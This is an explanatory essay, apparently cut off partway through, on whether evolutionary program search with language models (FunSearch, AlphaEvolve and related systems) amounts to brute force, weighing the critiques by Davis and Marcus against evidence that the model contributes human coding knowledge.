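# Is Evolutionary Program Search with Language Models More Than Brute Force?

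## How program search with a language model works

Evolutionary program search solves problems by repeatedly changing computer programs, scoring the results and building on the better ones. It comes from genetic programming, an older field in which the changes are picked at random from a list of permitted edits written by a person. In the newer systems a large language model writes the changes instead.

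Google DeepMind built the two best-known of these systems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which beat records in extremal combinatorics, the study of how large a collection can grow before it must contain some pattern. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on much longer programs and has also improved code that runs Google's data centres (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Open-source relatives such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve followed, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The Google engineer Tamulevičius announced that AlphaEvolve is now generally available on Google's cloud service.

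These systems have found previously unknown mathematical objects, trying up to millions of programs for a single result. People disagree about whether the discoveries or the number of attempts matters more.

### One turn of the loop

To start a run, a person must supply an evaluator, which is an automatic test that runs a program and returns a score, and a seed program, which can be trivial. Usually the person also writes a skeleton, the fixed part of the program around the piece that the search may change. The evaluator scores the seed, which goes into the archive, the store of programs that supplies examples for later prompts.

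The system then draws a few programs from the archive, favouring high scores, and pastes them into a prompt. FunSearch uses two programs. It labels the weaker one version 0 and the stronger one version 1, then ends the prompt with the header of an empty version 2. The proposer, which is the part of the system that suggests the next program, is a language model here, and it writes the body of version 2. Ordering the versions from lower to higher score points the model toward further improvement.

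According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the model writes four such continuations for every prompt, and 15 copies of this sampling process feed 140 evaluators in parallel. For cap sets, the problem described below, each program gets 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. The evaluator discards programs that crash, run out of time or return an invalid answer. The rest enter the archive with their scores, and the next prompt can include them.

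The language model does not change during a run. FunSearch used Codey, a code-writing model from Google, without further training. Improvements found during a run are therefore stored only in the archive, and the model receives them only through the two programs in its prompt.

That makes the archive's selection rule important. FunSearch splits its archive into ten "islands" that evolve separately. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and the offspring return to it. Every four hours the system wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, programs with identical scores on all test inputs form a cluster, and the chance of drawing cluster $i$ with score $s_i$ is

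$$P_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},\qquad T=T_0\left(1-\frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right),$$

where $n$ counts the programs on the island, $T_0=0.1$ and $N=30{,}000$. The "temperature" $T$ falls towards zero as programs accumulate, then jumps back up. Inside a cluster, shorter programs have better odds. If the scores are set sizes and enter the formula unscaled, one extra point multiplies a cluster's chance by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, even when $T$ is at its highest. Selection within an island is then very nearly a matter of taking the leaders, and most of the variety has to come from the islands and from the randomness of the model.

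### FunSearch and the cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of points with $n$ coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct points sum to zero in every coordinate. The arithmetic is modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0. Geometrically, no three points lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid.

In dimension 2, the points form a 3×3 grid. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are a cap set, and adding any of the other five points would complete a line. For example, (2,2) forms a line with (0,0) and (1,1) because the three points sum to (3,3), which is zero modulo 3. No cap set in the grid has more than four points. The card game Set is the same problem in dimension 4. Its 81 cards are the points, a "set" is a line, and players can lay out at most 20 cards without one.

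Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set before FunSearch had 496 of them, according to the table of records in *\(X\)-evolve* (2025).

FunSearch searches for the points indirectly, through a function that takes a point and returns a number, its priority. The model rewrites only this function. The rest of the program, called the skeleton, builds the set greedily. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line, until no such point is left. The skeleton computes all the priorities once, at the start, so they cannot depend on which points are already in the set.

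The seed function returns 0 for every point. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so on the 3×3 grid it adds (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), adds (1,0) and (1,1), and finds everything after that blocked. In every dimension, the seed produces exactly the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. No three distinct points of that kind sum to zero. Any point $v$ containing a 2 lies on a line with two of them, one obtained by replacing every 2 in $v$ with 0 and the other by replacing every 2 with 1. Both come before $v$ in dictionary order, so the skeleton has already added them and rejects $v$. In dimension 8 the seed therefore scores $2^8=256$, and reaching 496 or more requires a better priority function.

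In principle, the skeleton's greedy procedure can return any cap set, or a larger one containing it, if the priority function gives the set's members priority 1 and all other points priority 0. But a function that listed 512 points would be very long, and a model completing a short function is unlikely to write it. In practice, the search finds cap sets regular enough to describe in a few lines of arithmetic. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this preference for short descriptions is a main reason the method can handle such large problems.

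The skeleton also matters. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, point out that how good a priority function is depends on the procedure that uses it. Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch (2025), in *Greedy capsets*, tried the reverse procedure by hand, starting with all the points and repeatedly removing the one that lies on the most remaining lines. This natural rule always ends with a cap set of size $2^n$, which in dimension 8 is again 256.

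FunSearch found a cap set of size 512 in dimension 8. Checking it is easy, since each of its 130,816 pairs of points has exactly one third point that would complete a line, and a computer only has to confirm that this point is not in the set. Finding the set was hard, and only four of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, one would need about a hundred runs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

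In a cheaper test, Ellenberg and colleagues ran seven language models eight times each on the same problem, at 50 cents to 20 dollars a run. The best cap set had 448 points, well short of the published solution, even though some of the models might have had that solution in their training data. A run fifty times as long with one of the models reached 370 points, while the best of its eight short runs had reached 379. More trials in a single run evidently do not guarantee a better result.

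The record in dimension 8 still stood as of November 2026. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) lists 512 as the best known size there. It also constructs a record cap set of 1,104 points in dimension 9, whose two outer layers are both copies of the FunSearch set in slightly different coordinates.

FunSearch's other result is a better lower bound on the cap set capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension. If $c_n$ is the largest size in dimension $n$, the capacity is the limit of $c_n^{1/n}$ as $n$ grows. A product of cap sets is a cap set, so any single example gives a lower bound, but the 512-point set gives only $512^{1/8}\approx 2.18$, below the bound mathematicians already had. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch evolved priority functions for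 these too and raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Part of the gain came after the researchers noticed a symmetry in one evolved program and rebuilt the skeleton around it. All 15 of the runs that Romera-Paredes and colleagues tallied beat the old bound.

*\(X\)-evolve*, another system that pairs a language model with evolution, has since raised that record to 2.2203. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) then proved a bound above 2.2292 with a recursive construction of a different kind. The best upper bound is about 2.755, which leaves a wide range for the true value.

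### What AlphaEvolve changes

AlphaEvolve keeps the loop and enlarges almost everything in it. Novikov and colleagues contrast the two systems roughly as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code under evolution | one Python function of 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs with scores, a problem description, other feedback |
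| Model | small; larger ones gave no benefit | frontier models; stronger ones help |
| Model samples | millions | thousands |
| One evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Goal | one score | one or several |

The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and the rest of the code serves as a fixed skeleton. The prompt can include equations, excerpts from the literature or whole papers, along with the output of earlier programs. The model usually responds with an edit that specifies a passage of the current program and its replacement text. In 2025, the search used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to provide occasional better ones.

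Novikov and colleagues give an example in which AlphaEvolve improves an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with an accuracy of 0.796, the current one with 0.862, and a request for a new idea. The model first writes in English that the network is small and could benefit from more capacity and some regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. Its edit then increases the number of network blocks from three to six and replaces the training algorithm with a variant that includes such a penalty. A random mutator could make either change, but it would not give a reason first. Whether such reasons improve the edits is part of the dispute.

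The drop from millions of samples to thousands is a large gain in how efficiently AlphaEvolve uses the model, but it does not mean that AlphaEvolve does less searching overall. On many of the mathematical problems, the evolving program is itself a search algorithm that receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. One proposal from the model can therefore lead to an enormous number of trials that the sample count does not include. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single program.

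AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard numerical optimiser that searches for ways to multiply matrices with few such multiplications. After 15 successive changes to its training procedure, loss function and settings, the optimiser found the 48-multiplication method. Across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

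Whether a better model helps seems to depend on the set-up. The FunSearch experiments in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) cost about 10 dollars in model calls, and the mathematicians who ran them saw no improvement when they occasionally used larger models. Ellenberg and colleagues had also found little correlation between a model's price and its results. AlphaEvolve, however, does get better with stronger models. One plausible reason is that a strong model can make more use of a long file and a page of background than of a ten-line function and two examples.

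### Brute force, blind mutation and priors

Brute force means finding a solution by making many trials rather than by knowing where to look. It works in the 3×3 grid, where 54 of the 126 ways to choose four points are cap sets, so a random guess succeeds almost half the time. It is hopeless in dimension 8. There are about $10^{779}$ ways to choose 512 points, and the symmetries of the space turn the FunSearch set into fewer than $10^{35}$ different copies, so a random guess would hit one of them less than once in $10^{744}$ tries. FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from its model. It is therefore not brute force in the literal sense, and the remaining question is why it needed so many fewer tries than random guessing.

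Some of the search's advantage over brute force comes from selection alone, because the archive keeps partial progress. This is true even if mutation is blind, meaning that changes are random and made without regard to whether they are likely to help, such as swapping a plus sign for a minus at a random place. Suppose a solution needs three separate improvements, and a random change supplies any given one with probability 1/1,000. Getting all three at once takes about a billion tries on average. If the evaluator rewards each improvement as it arrives, and the archive keeps it, the search needs only about 3,000 tries. This reduction depends on the evaluator rewarding partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accordingly say that FunSearch works best when the score is graded rather than pass or fail, evaluation is efficient, and a person can write a program skeleton that isolates the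 part to evolve.

The remaining saving can come from the proposer's prior, the probabilities it gives to possible programs before any of them is scored. A blind mutator spreads its probability evenly over the permitted edits, most of which break the program or do nothing. A language model trained on a vast amount of human code gives far more probability to programs that run, and perhaps to programs that embody a sensible idea. If a fraction $p$ of its proposals would solve the problem, then at least one of $N$ independent proposals succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and the first success takes $1/p$ proposals on average. A search that draws a million samples can therefore look like brute force even if its success depends almost entirely on a prior that raised $p from nearly zero to one in a million.

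DeepMind's researchers have described the model's role differently over time. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believed that the model in FunSearch made little use of the problem's context and regarded it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's models use world knowledge to choose which changes to make.

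### Three comparisons

Someone who calls FunSearch brute force may mean that a random mutator would have done about as well. They may instead mean that the model matters but the evolution doesn't, because the same model would have found the same program if asked often enough. Or they may mean that the people who wrote the skeleton had already done the hard part. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own comparison. Ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed, exist for all three.

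A comparison between the model and a blind proposer keeps the skeleton, evaluator and archive the same and changes only the source of new programs. The difference in results measures the combined contribution of the model's prior and its ability to pick up patterns from the examples in the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because someone has to write the blind proposer's list of permitted edits, and a well-chosen list already contains knowledge of the problem. Testing the same number of programs from each source also doesn't equalize compute, since a model call takes much more than a random edit, which takes almost none.

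Independent sampling asks the same model many times for a new program, with no feedback from earlier ones, and keeps the best. Comparing evolution with independent sampling on the same budget therefore tests whether the feedback helps. If evolution finds better programs, the archive is contributing something that the model's prior does not contain. If the two do equally well, the system is guessing repeatedly from a good prior, which can be very useful but is different from a search that builds on what it finds. A model could beat blind mutation by a wide margin even if its archive added nothing.

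The people who set up the system contribute the formulation, which is how a problem is made searchable, including what may vary and what is scored. An experimenter can remove a skeleton or the background in a prompt and measure how much worse the results get, but it is much harder to measure the effect of deciding to look for admissible sets instead of cap sets, or of choosing a problem that has a graded score. Accounts of how much work formulation takes also differ. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that steered it towards valid solutions. Most of AlphaEvolve's new mathematical results answer questions suggested by two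 outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to pose them to the system.

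## The view that it is trial and error with better guesses

On the sceptical view, a language model improves the guesses in an evolutionary search without understanding what the guesses are for. The dispute is over how much credit the model deserves. Everyone agrees that FunSearch resembles older methods, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves accept that it is broadly a form of genetic programming. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the most detailed case against the model in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), less than a month after the FunSearch paper appeared.

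### The argument from the prompt

FunSearch shows a language model two functions and asks for another one like them, and it does this about a million times. People normally ask a model the question they want answered, and Davis calls FunSearch's approach "off-the-charts weird". According to Davis, the prompt reveals neither the problem nor the program that will use the new function. Anything in the model's training data about cap sets or greedy algorithms is therefore irrelevant, and only the evolutionary algorithm steers the search towards large cap sets.

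Suppose someone replaced FunSearch's model with an AI of superhuman mathematical ability, which could state the exact cap set capacity and prove the answer correct. FunSearch would still give this AI two functions and a request for a third. The AI would have no opportunity to use its ability, and Davis sees no reason to think the system would work at all.

The argument runs as follows:

1. FunSearch's prompt does not state the problem or show the program that will use the model's answer.
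2. Without that information, a model cannot apply mathematical knowledge to the problem, however much it has.
3. The remaining guidance comes from the evaluator and the archive, which pick out the few useful results from about a million attempts.
4. FunSearch's success is therefore no evidence that the model knows mathematics or can reason about it.

The model could still matter in another way. Davis thinks the success implies something about which priority functions count as similar for the model. If good functions tend to be similar, in this sense, to slightly better ones, a search that repeatedly prompts the model for similar functions can improve step by step. Davis doubts that anyone could say much more about why the method worked.

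### What the prompt contains

The prompt names the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues print the full cap set skeleton in their supplement. It opens with the line "Finds large cap sets," and a second line describes the priority function as returning the priority for adding a point to the cap set. FunSearch keeps both lines when it builds a prompt by copying the skeleton's layout, removing the other functions and inserting two programs from the archive.

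Davis is right that the prompt omits the surrounding program, including the greedy procedure and the evaluator. The prompt shows which of the two functions scored higher, but not their scores or which dimension the evaluator will test.

Even so, the superhuman AI in the thought experiment would have enough information to solve the problem. It could guess that another program adds points in order of priority, and write a function that gives top priority to the members of the best cap set in each dimension. The search could then end after one reply, so the design of FunSearch does not stop a sufficiently capable model from using its knowledge.

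Romera-Paredes and colleagues believed that the model made little use of the description. One could test this by replacing "cap set" with a made-up word and checking whether the results got worse. Their ablations remove the skeleton, the evolution, the islands and the second example program, but not the description. Davis may well be right that the model ignored the problem, but the prompt does not prove it.

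It also doesn't follow from the missing information that the model uses no mathematical knowledge. A programmer who had no idea what two functions were for could still notice that the better one treats all coordinates alike, and could extend the pattern. That takes some skill with code and arithmetic but no knowledge of cap sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues include two programs in each prompt so that the model can pick up such patterns, and they found that two worked better than one. This kind of skill is compatible with the "shallowness" Davis sees in the model's apparent understanding, but not with his stronger claim that FunSearch does not call on mathematical knowledge or reasoning to any degree.

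Most of the progress took far fewer than a million attempts. Davis obtained exact figures from DeepMind for FunSearch's best run on a large admissible set, which has 3,003 elements when complete.

| Calls to the model | Elements still missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 |

The first 5 percent of the calls closed 94 percent of the gap, and the other 95 percent were used on the last 75 elements. Davis calls the early speed astonishing. This was the best of five runs, so a typical run would look less impressive. Still, "trial and error" describes the long final stretch better than the beginning.

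### Short programs and simple skeletons

Davis also questions the FunSearch designers' explanation for its success, that it favours short programs and so can handle very large problems. Davis finds this preference plausible but sees no evidence for it, because nobody had carefully examined the code that Codey was trained on.

The supplement reports that three runs found a complete admissible set of one type without any instruction to look for symmetry. All three sets had a particular symmetry, although fewer than 1 percent of the complete sets of that type have it. Symmetric sets have shorter descriptions, so this is some evidence of a preference for shorter programs. But the preference need not come from the model, because the archive also favours shorter programs when it selects examples for the prompt.

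A related objection concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch "in a loose sense" looks for solutions for which this length is small. Davis replies that a program of about 40 lines could find the size of the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. That program would take impossibly long to run, but a search for the shortest description would return something like it. The objection refutes the claim in its formal sense, but the loose claim still holds because FunSearch's time limit excludes such programs and leaves those that are both short and fast.

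The simplicity of the skeleton surprised Davis too. He suggested trying priorities that depend on the points already chosen, or a search that can go back and swap points. According to the supplement, FunSearch's designers had tried something like the first idea, and it gave no better results. Davis also disagrees with them that the skeleton leaves the model the part that is usually hardest to invent. He argues that a good new skeleton is harder to write than a good priority function, and that the need to keep the model away from the skeleton is another sign of shallow understanding. By that standard AlphaEvolve's models do better, since they rewrite whole files, including the search procedures.

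One experiment in the supplement supports the sceptics' emphasis on the machinery. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave five admissible-set problems to a conventional constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without hints written by hand, the solver completed only the smallest set, while FunSearch completed four of the five. At least some of FunSearch's advantage may come from searching for short programs rather than for the set itself, and any proposer that writes programs would have that advantage too.

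### The charge of overselling

Critics objected to Google DeepMind's publicity as much as to the method. In *FunSearch*, the company's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) credited the system with the first discoveries made with language models on open problems in the mathematical sciences, and anticipated progress on society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges. Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, called the research paper clever and its title accurate, but accused the publicity team of overselling it.

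Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, argues that the model had a narrow, prescribed role inside a larger system and did not solve the problem on its own. He notes that people had to write new code for each mathematical problem. He also says that the cap set problem was not the biggest in mathematics, that there was no evidence it had been unsolvable, and that the solution was probably not very general.

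Several of these points concern the importance of the result and could all be true even if the model had shown real insight. The need for new code bears more directly on how the search works. In the skeleton for symmetric admissible sets, roughly 90 lines of human-written code surround a function that initially returns zero. People therefore contributed a great deal, but this does not show how well a weaker proposer would have done with the same code.

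The doubt about generality has held up least well. Davis raised similar doubts in 2024, asking how many problems the team had tried before reporting success on four and judging FunSearch to be among the "most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. But Omar Fawzi (2026), one of FunSearch's designers, describes the approach in his lecture slides, *FunSearch*, as very widely applied and credits AlphaEvolve with advances on hundreds of mathematical problems.

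Fawzi's new example is a search for proofs, which the FunSearch paper had placed outside the method's scope because a proof attempt usually gets no partial credit. To prove that a polynomial $P(x)$ never falls below a number $\gamma$, one can write $P(x)-\gamma$ as a sum of squares, since squares are never negative. Standard software can find such a sum, but the calculation quickly becomes too large. Fawzi and Mostafa Taheri evolve code that splits the calculation into smaller pieces, and they give the code a graded score based on how much it reduces the size. In preliminary results, they found a shorter proof for a polynomial used to detect quantum entanglement.

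This extension is more consistent with Davis's account of the conditions the method needs than with his forecast. Davis suspected that FunSearch would not work at all without the conditions its designers had listed, such as a graded score. Fawzi still lists fast, graded evaluation among the features that mattered, calls the choice of skeleton crucial, and says that simply asking a language model for the answer does not work.

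### What changes with AlphaEvolve

The argument from the prompt does not apply to AlphaEvolve, whose prompts can describe the problem in full, and Ernest Davis does not repeat it in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He concedes that the wider range of successes answers the earlier doubt about whether the method would work on other problems, and he calls AlphaEvolve's practical results impressive. AlphaEvolve improved the use of Google's data-centre resources by 0.7 percent, cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 percent, and sped up other computations by 32 and 15 percent. These gains are modest and internal to one company, but they are engineering results, and in 2024 Davis had seen essentially no reason to expect FunSearch or any related technique to help with pressing engineering challenges.

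Davis calls the drop from millions of model samples to thousands "a remarkable and unexpected improvement" and would like to understand in depth how it came about. He considers most of the other differences from FunSearch normal engineering progress from one version to the next.

The number of samples may have dropped because a stronger model with a better description of the problem makes better proposals, in which case knowledge is replacing trials. Or the trials may have moved into the evolved programs, many of which run their own searches. Stronger models help AlphaEvolve, which supports the first explanation, but its evaluations are also much longer, which supports the second. Because the model, prompt, evaluation time and problems all changed together, we can't tell from the two sample counts how much each contributed.

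Davis maintains several other doubts:

- **Importance.** AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the true count for real matrices is somewhere between 50 and 144. AlphaEvolve also found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where the record was 592 and the known upper limit is 868. Davis suspects that the theoretical work behind the earlier record is more interesting mathematically and more likely to lead somewhere.
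- **Missing information.** DeepMind had described the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set records, but not the more than 37 on which it did not. Nor had it said how much human time, how many attempts or how much computing each result took. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and Davis could not tell how well it works without expert adjustment.
- **Scope.** The system can address only a narrow range of problems, even within mathematics. Davis therefore objects to headlines about "general-purpose" science AI, and to the word "scientific" in the paper's title.

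These doubts do not imply that the model lacks mathematical knowledge, since a system could use all of its model's knowledge and still be narrow or produce unimportant results.

Some specialists in evolutionary computing describe the system as the sceptics do but disagree with them about the model. *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, an essay by an academic in that field, says that one could call AlphaEvolve merely genetic programming with a language model, and that evolutionary algorithms were beating human solutions long before it. But the essay also argues that the model mainly contributes existing human knowledge about the problem, which reduces the need to try things at random.

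### What the sceptical view predicts

If the model supplies little more than varied, working code, then a proposer that needs little compute and has no knowledge of language should do nearly as well with the same skeleton and evaluator. A reader commenting on Marcus's article compared FunSearch to the fable of stone soup, in which the ingredients other than the stone make the soup, and suggested that a random program generator could have produced the same result.

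Davis does not go that far, since FunSearch's designers had tried random mutation and it did much worse than the model, though better than they expected. He makes the weaker claim that the model guesses well for reasons unrelated to mathematical understanding. If he is right, removing the description of the problem should make little difference, and using a model that is better at mathematics but no better at writing code should not help.

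FunSearch's supplement compares Codey with StarCoder, an open model trained on code, and the results are compatible with this version of the view. StarCoder never completed the large admissible set in five runs, while Codey did so twice. StarCoder's sets were still large enough to beat the previous bound on the cap set capacity. AlphaEvolve's greater dependence on strong models is harder to reconcile with this version, unless those models help only because they write better code.

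Random edits are also a weak stand-in for the alternatives to a language model. Davis asked whether DeepMind had tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results and so can train it to make better proposals. Alhussein Fawzi, another of FunSearch's designers, replied that the team had used it to search directly for mathematical constructions, where it did poorly on large problems, but had not yet tried it on programs.

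## The view that the model carries human knowledge into the search

One can accept all of Davis's points about FunSearch's sparse prompt and still deny that its search is blind. The model learned from an enormous amount of code that people wrote for their own purposes, so its edits reflect what programmers tend to do. On this view, the people who wrote that code did much of the work of finding good programs before the run began.

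### Imitating how programmers edit

Lehman, Jain and colleagues made this argument in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), more than a year before FunSearch appeared. They start from the familiar problem that random edits in genetic programming rarely help. Programmers do better because they make several changes that belong together, such as renaming a variable everywhere it occurs. Public code repositories record these habits by storing each change with a short message describing its purpose.

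Lehman and colleagues used a language model trained to predict the change a programmer made to a file, given the file and the message describing the change. During evolution, the system supplies a message, such as "Small change to make_walker function", and the model writes a matching edit. In a small test, one edit from this model could repair several bugs at once, which random mutation almost never did.

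The main experiment used Sodarace, a simulation in which two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs travel across terrain. The researchers wrote a few barely working robots as seeds. An archive sorted the evolved robots by height, width and mass into 1,728 compartments and kept the best one in each. Each run tested about a million edits, and the runs from most seeds filled nearly all the compartments.

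The model was trained on Python code but not on Sodarace programs, so it could not have been copying known robots. The Python training seems to have helped, because the model's edits worked better when programs built robots by calling the methods of a small class, as ordinary Python code does, than when they filled in a raw data structure. Both formats can describe the same robots, but the first is closer to the code in the training data.

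Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that although a model's existing knowledge can get it started on a new task, extrapolating principles from that knowledge is much harder and will probably require further training. The model performed much better when they retrained it on its own successful edits, but FunSearch does not retrain its model this way.

*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can perform crossover, the evolutionary term for combining parts of several parents, without being given an instruction. The system pastes a few parent texts into a prompt, one after another, and treats whatever the model writes next as the child. Because the model has learned to continue text, it tends to continue the pattern that the parents share. FunSearch's prompts work in much the same way.

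The method works for Python programs, equations and English sentences. It also works for strings of 0s and 1s, where knowledge of the world is of little use, so the parents in the prompt can supply much of the guidance by themselves. Showing that the model also contributes knowledge from its training requires evidence that separates the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the parents.

### What a model could inherit

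"Human knowledge" could mean several things here, and each would leave different evidence.

| What the model may inherit | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency in working code | Renaming a variable everywhere it occurs | Better results than random edits, even on an unfamiliar problem that the prompt does not describe |
| Known techniques of a field | Adding a standard penalty against overfitting | Published methods in the evolved programs that were not in the prompt or seed, and worse results when the prompt hides what the problem is |
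| Judgment about promising directions | Pursuing an idea that does not yet raise the score | The model's preferences among unscored programs predict which ones lead to the best descendants |

The Sodarace experiment is good evidence of fluency. A footnote by Ellenberg and colleagues gives a suggestive example for known techniques. Their version of FunSearch often found a correct test for prime numbers in its first round, but it had much more trouble with a test for numbers that are five less than a prime, even though this second test only has to add 5 to its input and run the first. The difference is probably because the training data contain many tests for primes and hardly any for numbers five below them.

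Judgment is the hardest kind of knowledge to detect in FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, because the score decides which programs survive. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, gave a model's judgment a more direct role, though they were training a game-playing agent, not searching for programs. They argue that formulas for novelty or interest tend to reward trivial variations, whereas people recognise what is interesting without being able to define it. People write a great deal about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their writing may have absorbed their sense of what is interesting.

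To test this, they trained agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 boring variants, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible tasks. An agent that practised tasks at random learned 4 of them. One that focused on tasks where its success rate was changing learned 55. When GPT-3 also picked out the boring tasks, so that the agent rarely practised them, it learned 82, including 14 of the 15 worthwhile ones. A filter that used the researchers' own list of worthwhile tasks did hardly any better.

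This shows that a model can reproduce a human judgment well enough to speed up learning. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the prompt included examples of such choices. The judgment was also easy. Recognising that collecting six pieces of wood is much like collecting five is much easier than knowing which mathematical idea will prove useful after a thousand more edits.

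### Does a more knowledgeable model search better?

If known techniques and judgment make a big difference, larger models should need fewer attempts, because they generally know more. *\(X\)-evolve* tested this with six models on a problem about error-free communication. The alphabet has 13 symbols arranged in a circle, and a receiver may confuse neighbouring symbols. The task is to find the largest set of five-symbol messages that the receiver can always tell apart. The best known set has 9,633 messages. Each model had three runs of at most 10,000 calls.

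| Model | Parameters | Calls needed to match the record | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 1,287; 2,141; 1,037 | 1,488 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 72 billion | 736; 1,211; 4,199 | 2,049 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 32 billion | 1,132; 503; 2,507 | 1,381 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | 2,077; 456; 3,680 | 2,071 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 8 billion | never matched it | – |
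| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 billion | 147; 1,061; 1,181 | 796 |

Five of the six models did about equally well, and the smallest had the lowest average. *X-evolve* explains this by arguing that the search depends on understanding the prompt, including the earlier programs in it, and not on prior knowledge. The one failure, the DeepSeek model, fits this explanation. It often ignored the instructions, while a Llama model of the same size followed them and succeeded.

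Ellenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern on another problem, choosing points on a 64×64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Seven models averaged between 86.6 and 89.3 points, although the most expensive, GPT-4o, cost about 40 times as much per run as the cheapest. GPT-4o had the best average on this problem but was among the worst on a problem about prime numbers.

These results are evidence against a large advantage from the extra knowledge in bigger models. They do not show that prior knowledge matters little, because every model had learned from a huge amount of human code and text, and needed that training even to understand a prompt. The strong results of both Qwen Coder models, which specialise in code, suggest that fluency in code helps. The experiment could also have missed a moderate advantage for bigger models, because it had only three runs per model and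 results differed up to eightfold between runs of the same model.

*X-evolve*'s design may also have reduced the need for knowledge. Its model writes a program with several alternatives at chosen places, and an ordinary search algorithm then tries combinations of them. One such program covered about $10^{15}$ combinations, so the model did not have to guess the right one. For problems of this type, the prompt also included a hint about which symbols to compare, to steer the model towards symmetry. *X-evolve* reports that the hint helped greatly. With this hint, a model that would have looked for symmetry anyway had less chance to show its advantage.

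Meyerson and colleagues, by contrast, found that crossover improves with more capable models, as AlphaEvolve does.

### The precedent of AM and Eurisko

Researchers faced this question long before language models. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that explored mathematics by modifying short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, each of which defined a mathematical concept. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM started with about a hundred incomplete concepts, such as the union of two sets, and rediscovered hundreds of familiar ones in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

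AM chose its next steps using many heuristics, rules of thumb that Lenat calls "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*. Under one rule, when some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM defined the overlap as a new concept. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how this led to prime numbers. AM found that some factorisations are pairs, defined these as a new concept, and looked at which numbers they came from. Another rule then restricted addition to primes, and AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, which concerns writing even numbers as sums of primes.

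In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed much of AM's success to the language in which it represented its concepts, though its heuristics had at first seemed to explain that success. AM edited Lisp code in standard ways, such as dropping an argument or replacing one function with another. These edits often turned one useful mathematical concept into another only because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics.

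An edit to a Lisp program can produce a basis for the concept of number, even if it is made without any thought of counting. A Lisp test for whether two lists are equal can compare their first items and then apply itself to the remaining items. If an edit deletes the comparison, the test only checks whether both lists end at the same time, and so whether they have the same length. AM derived its test for equal length from a test for equal lists.

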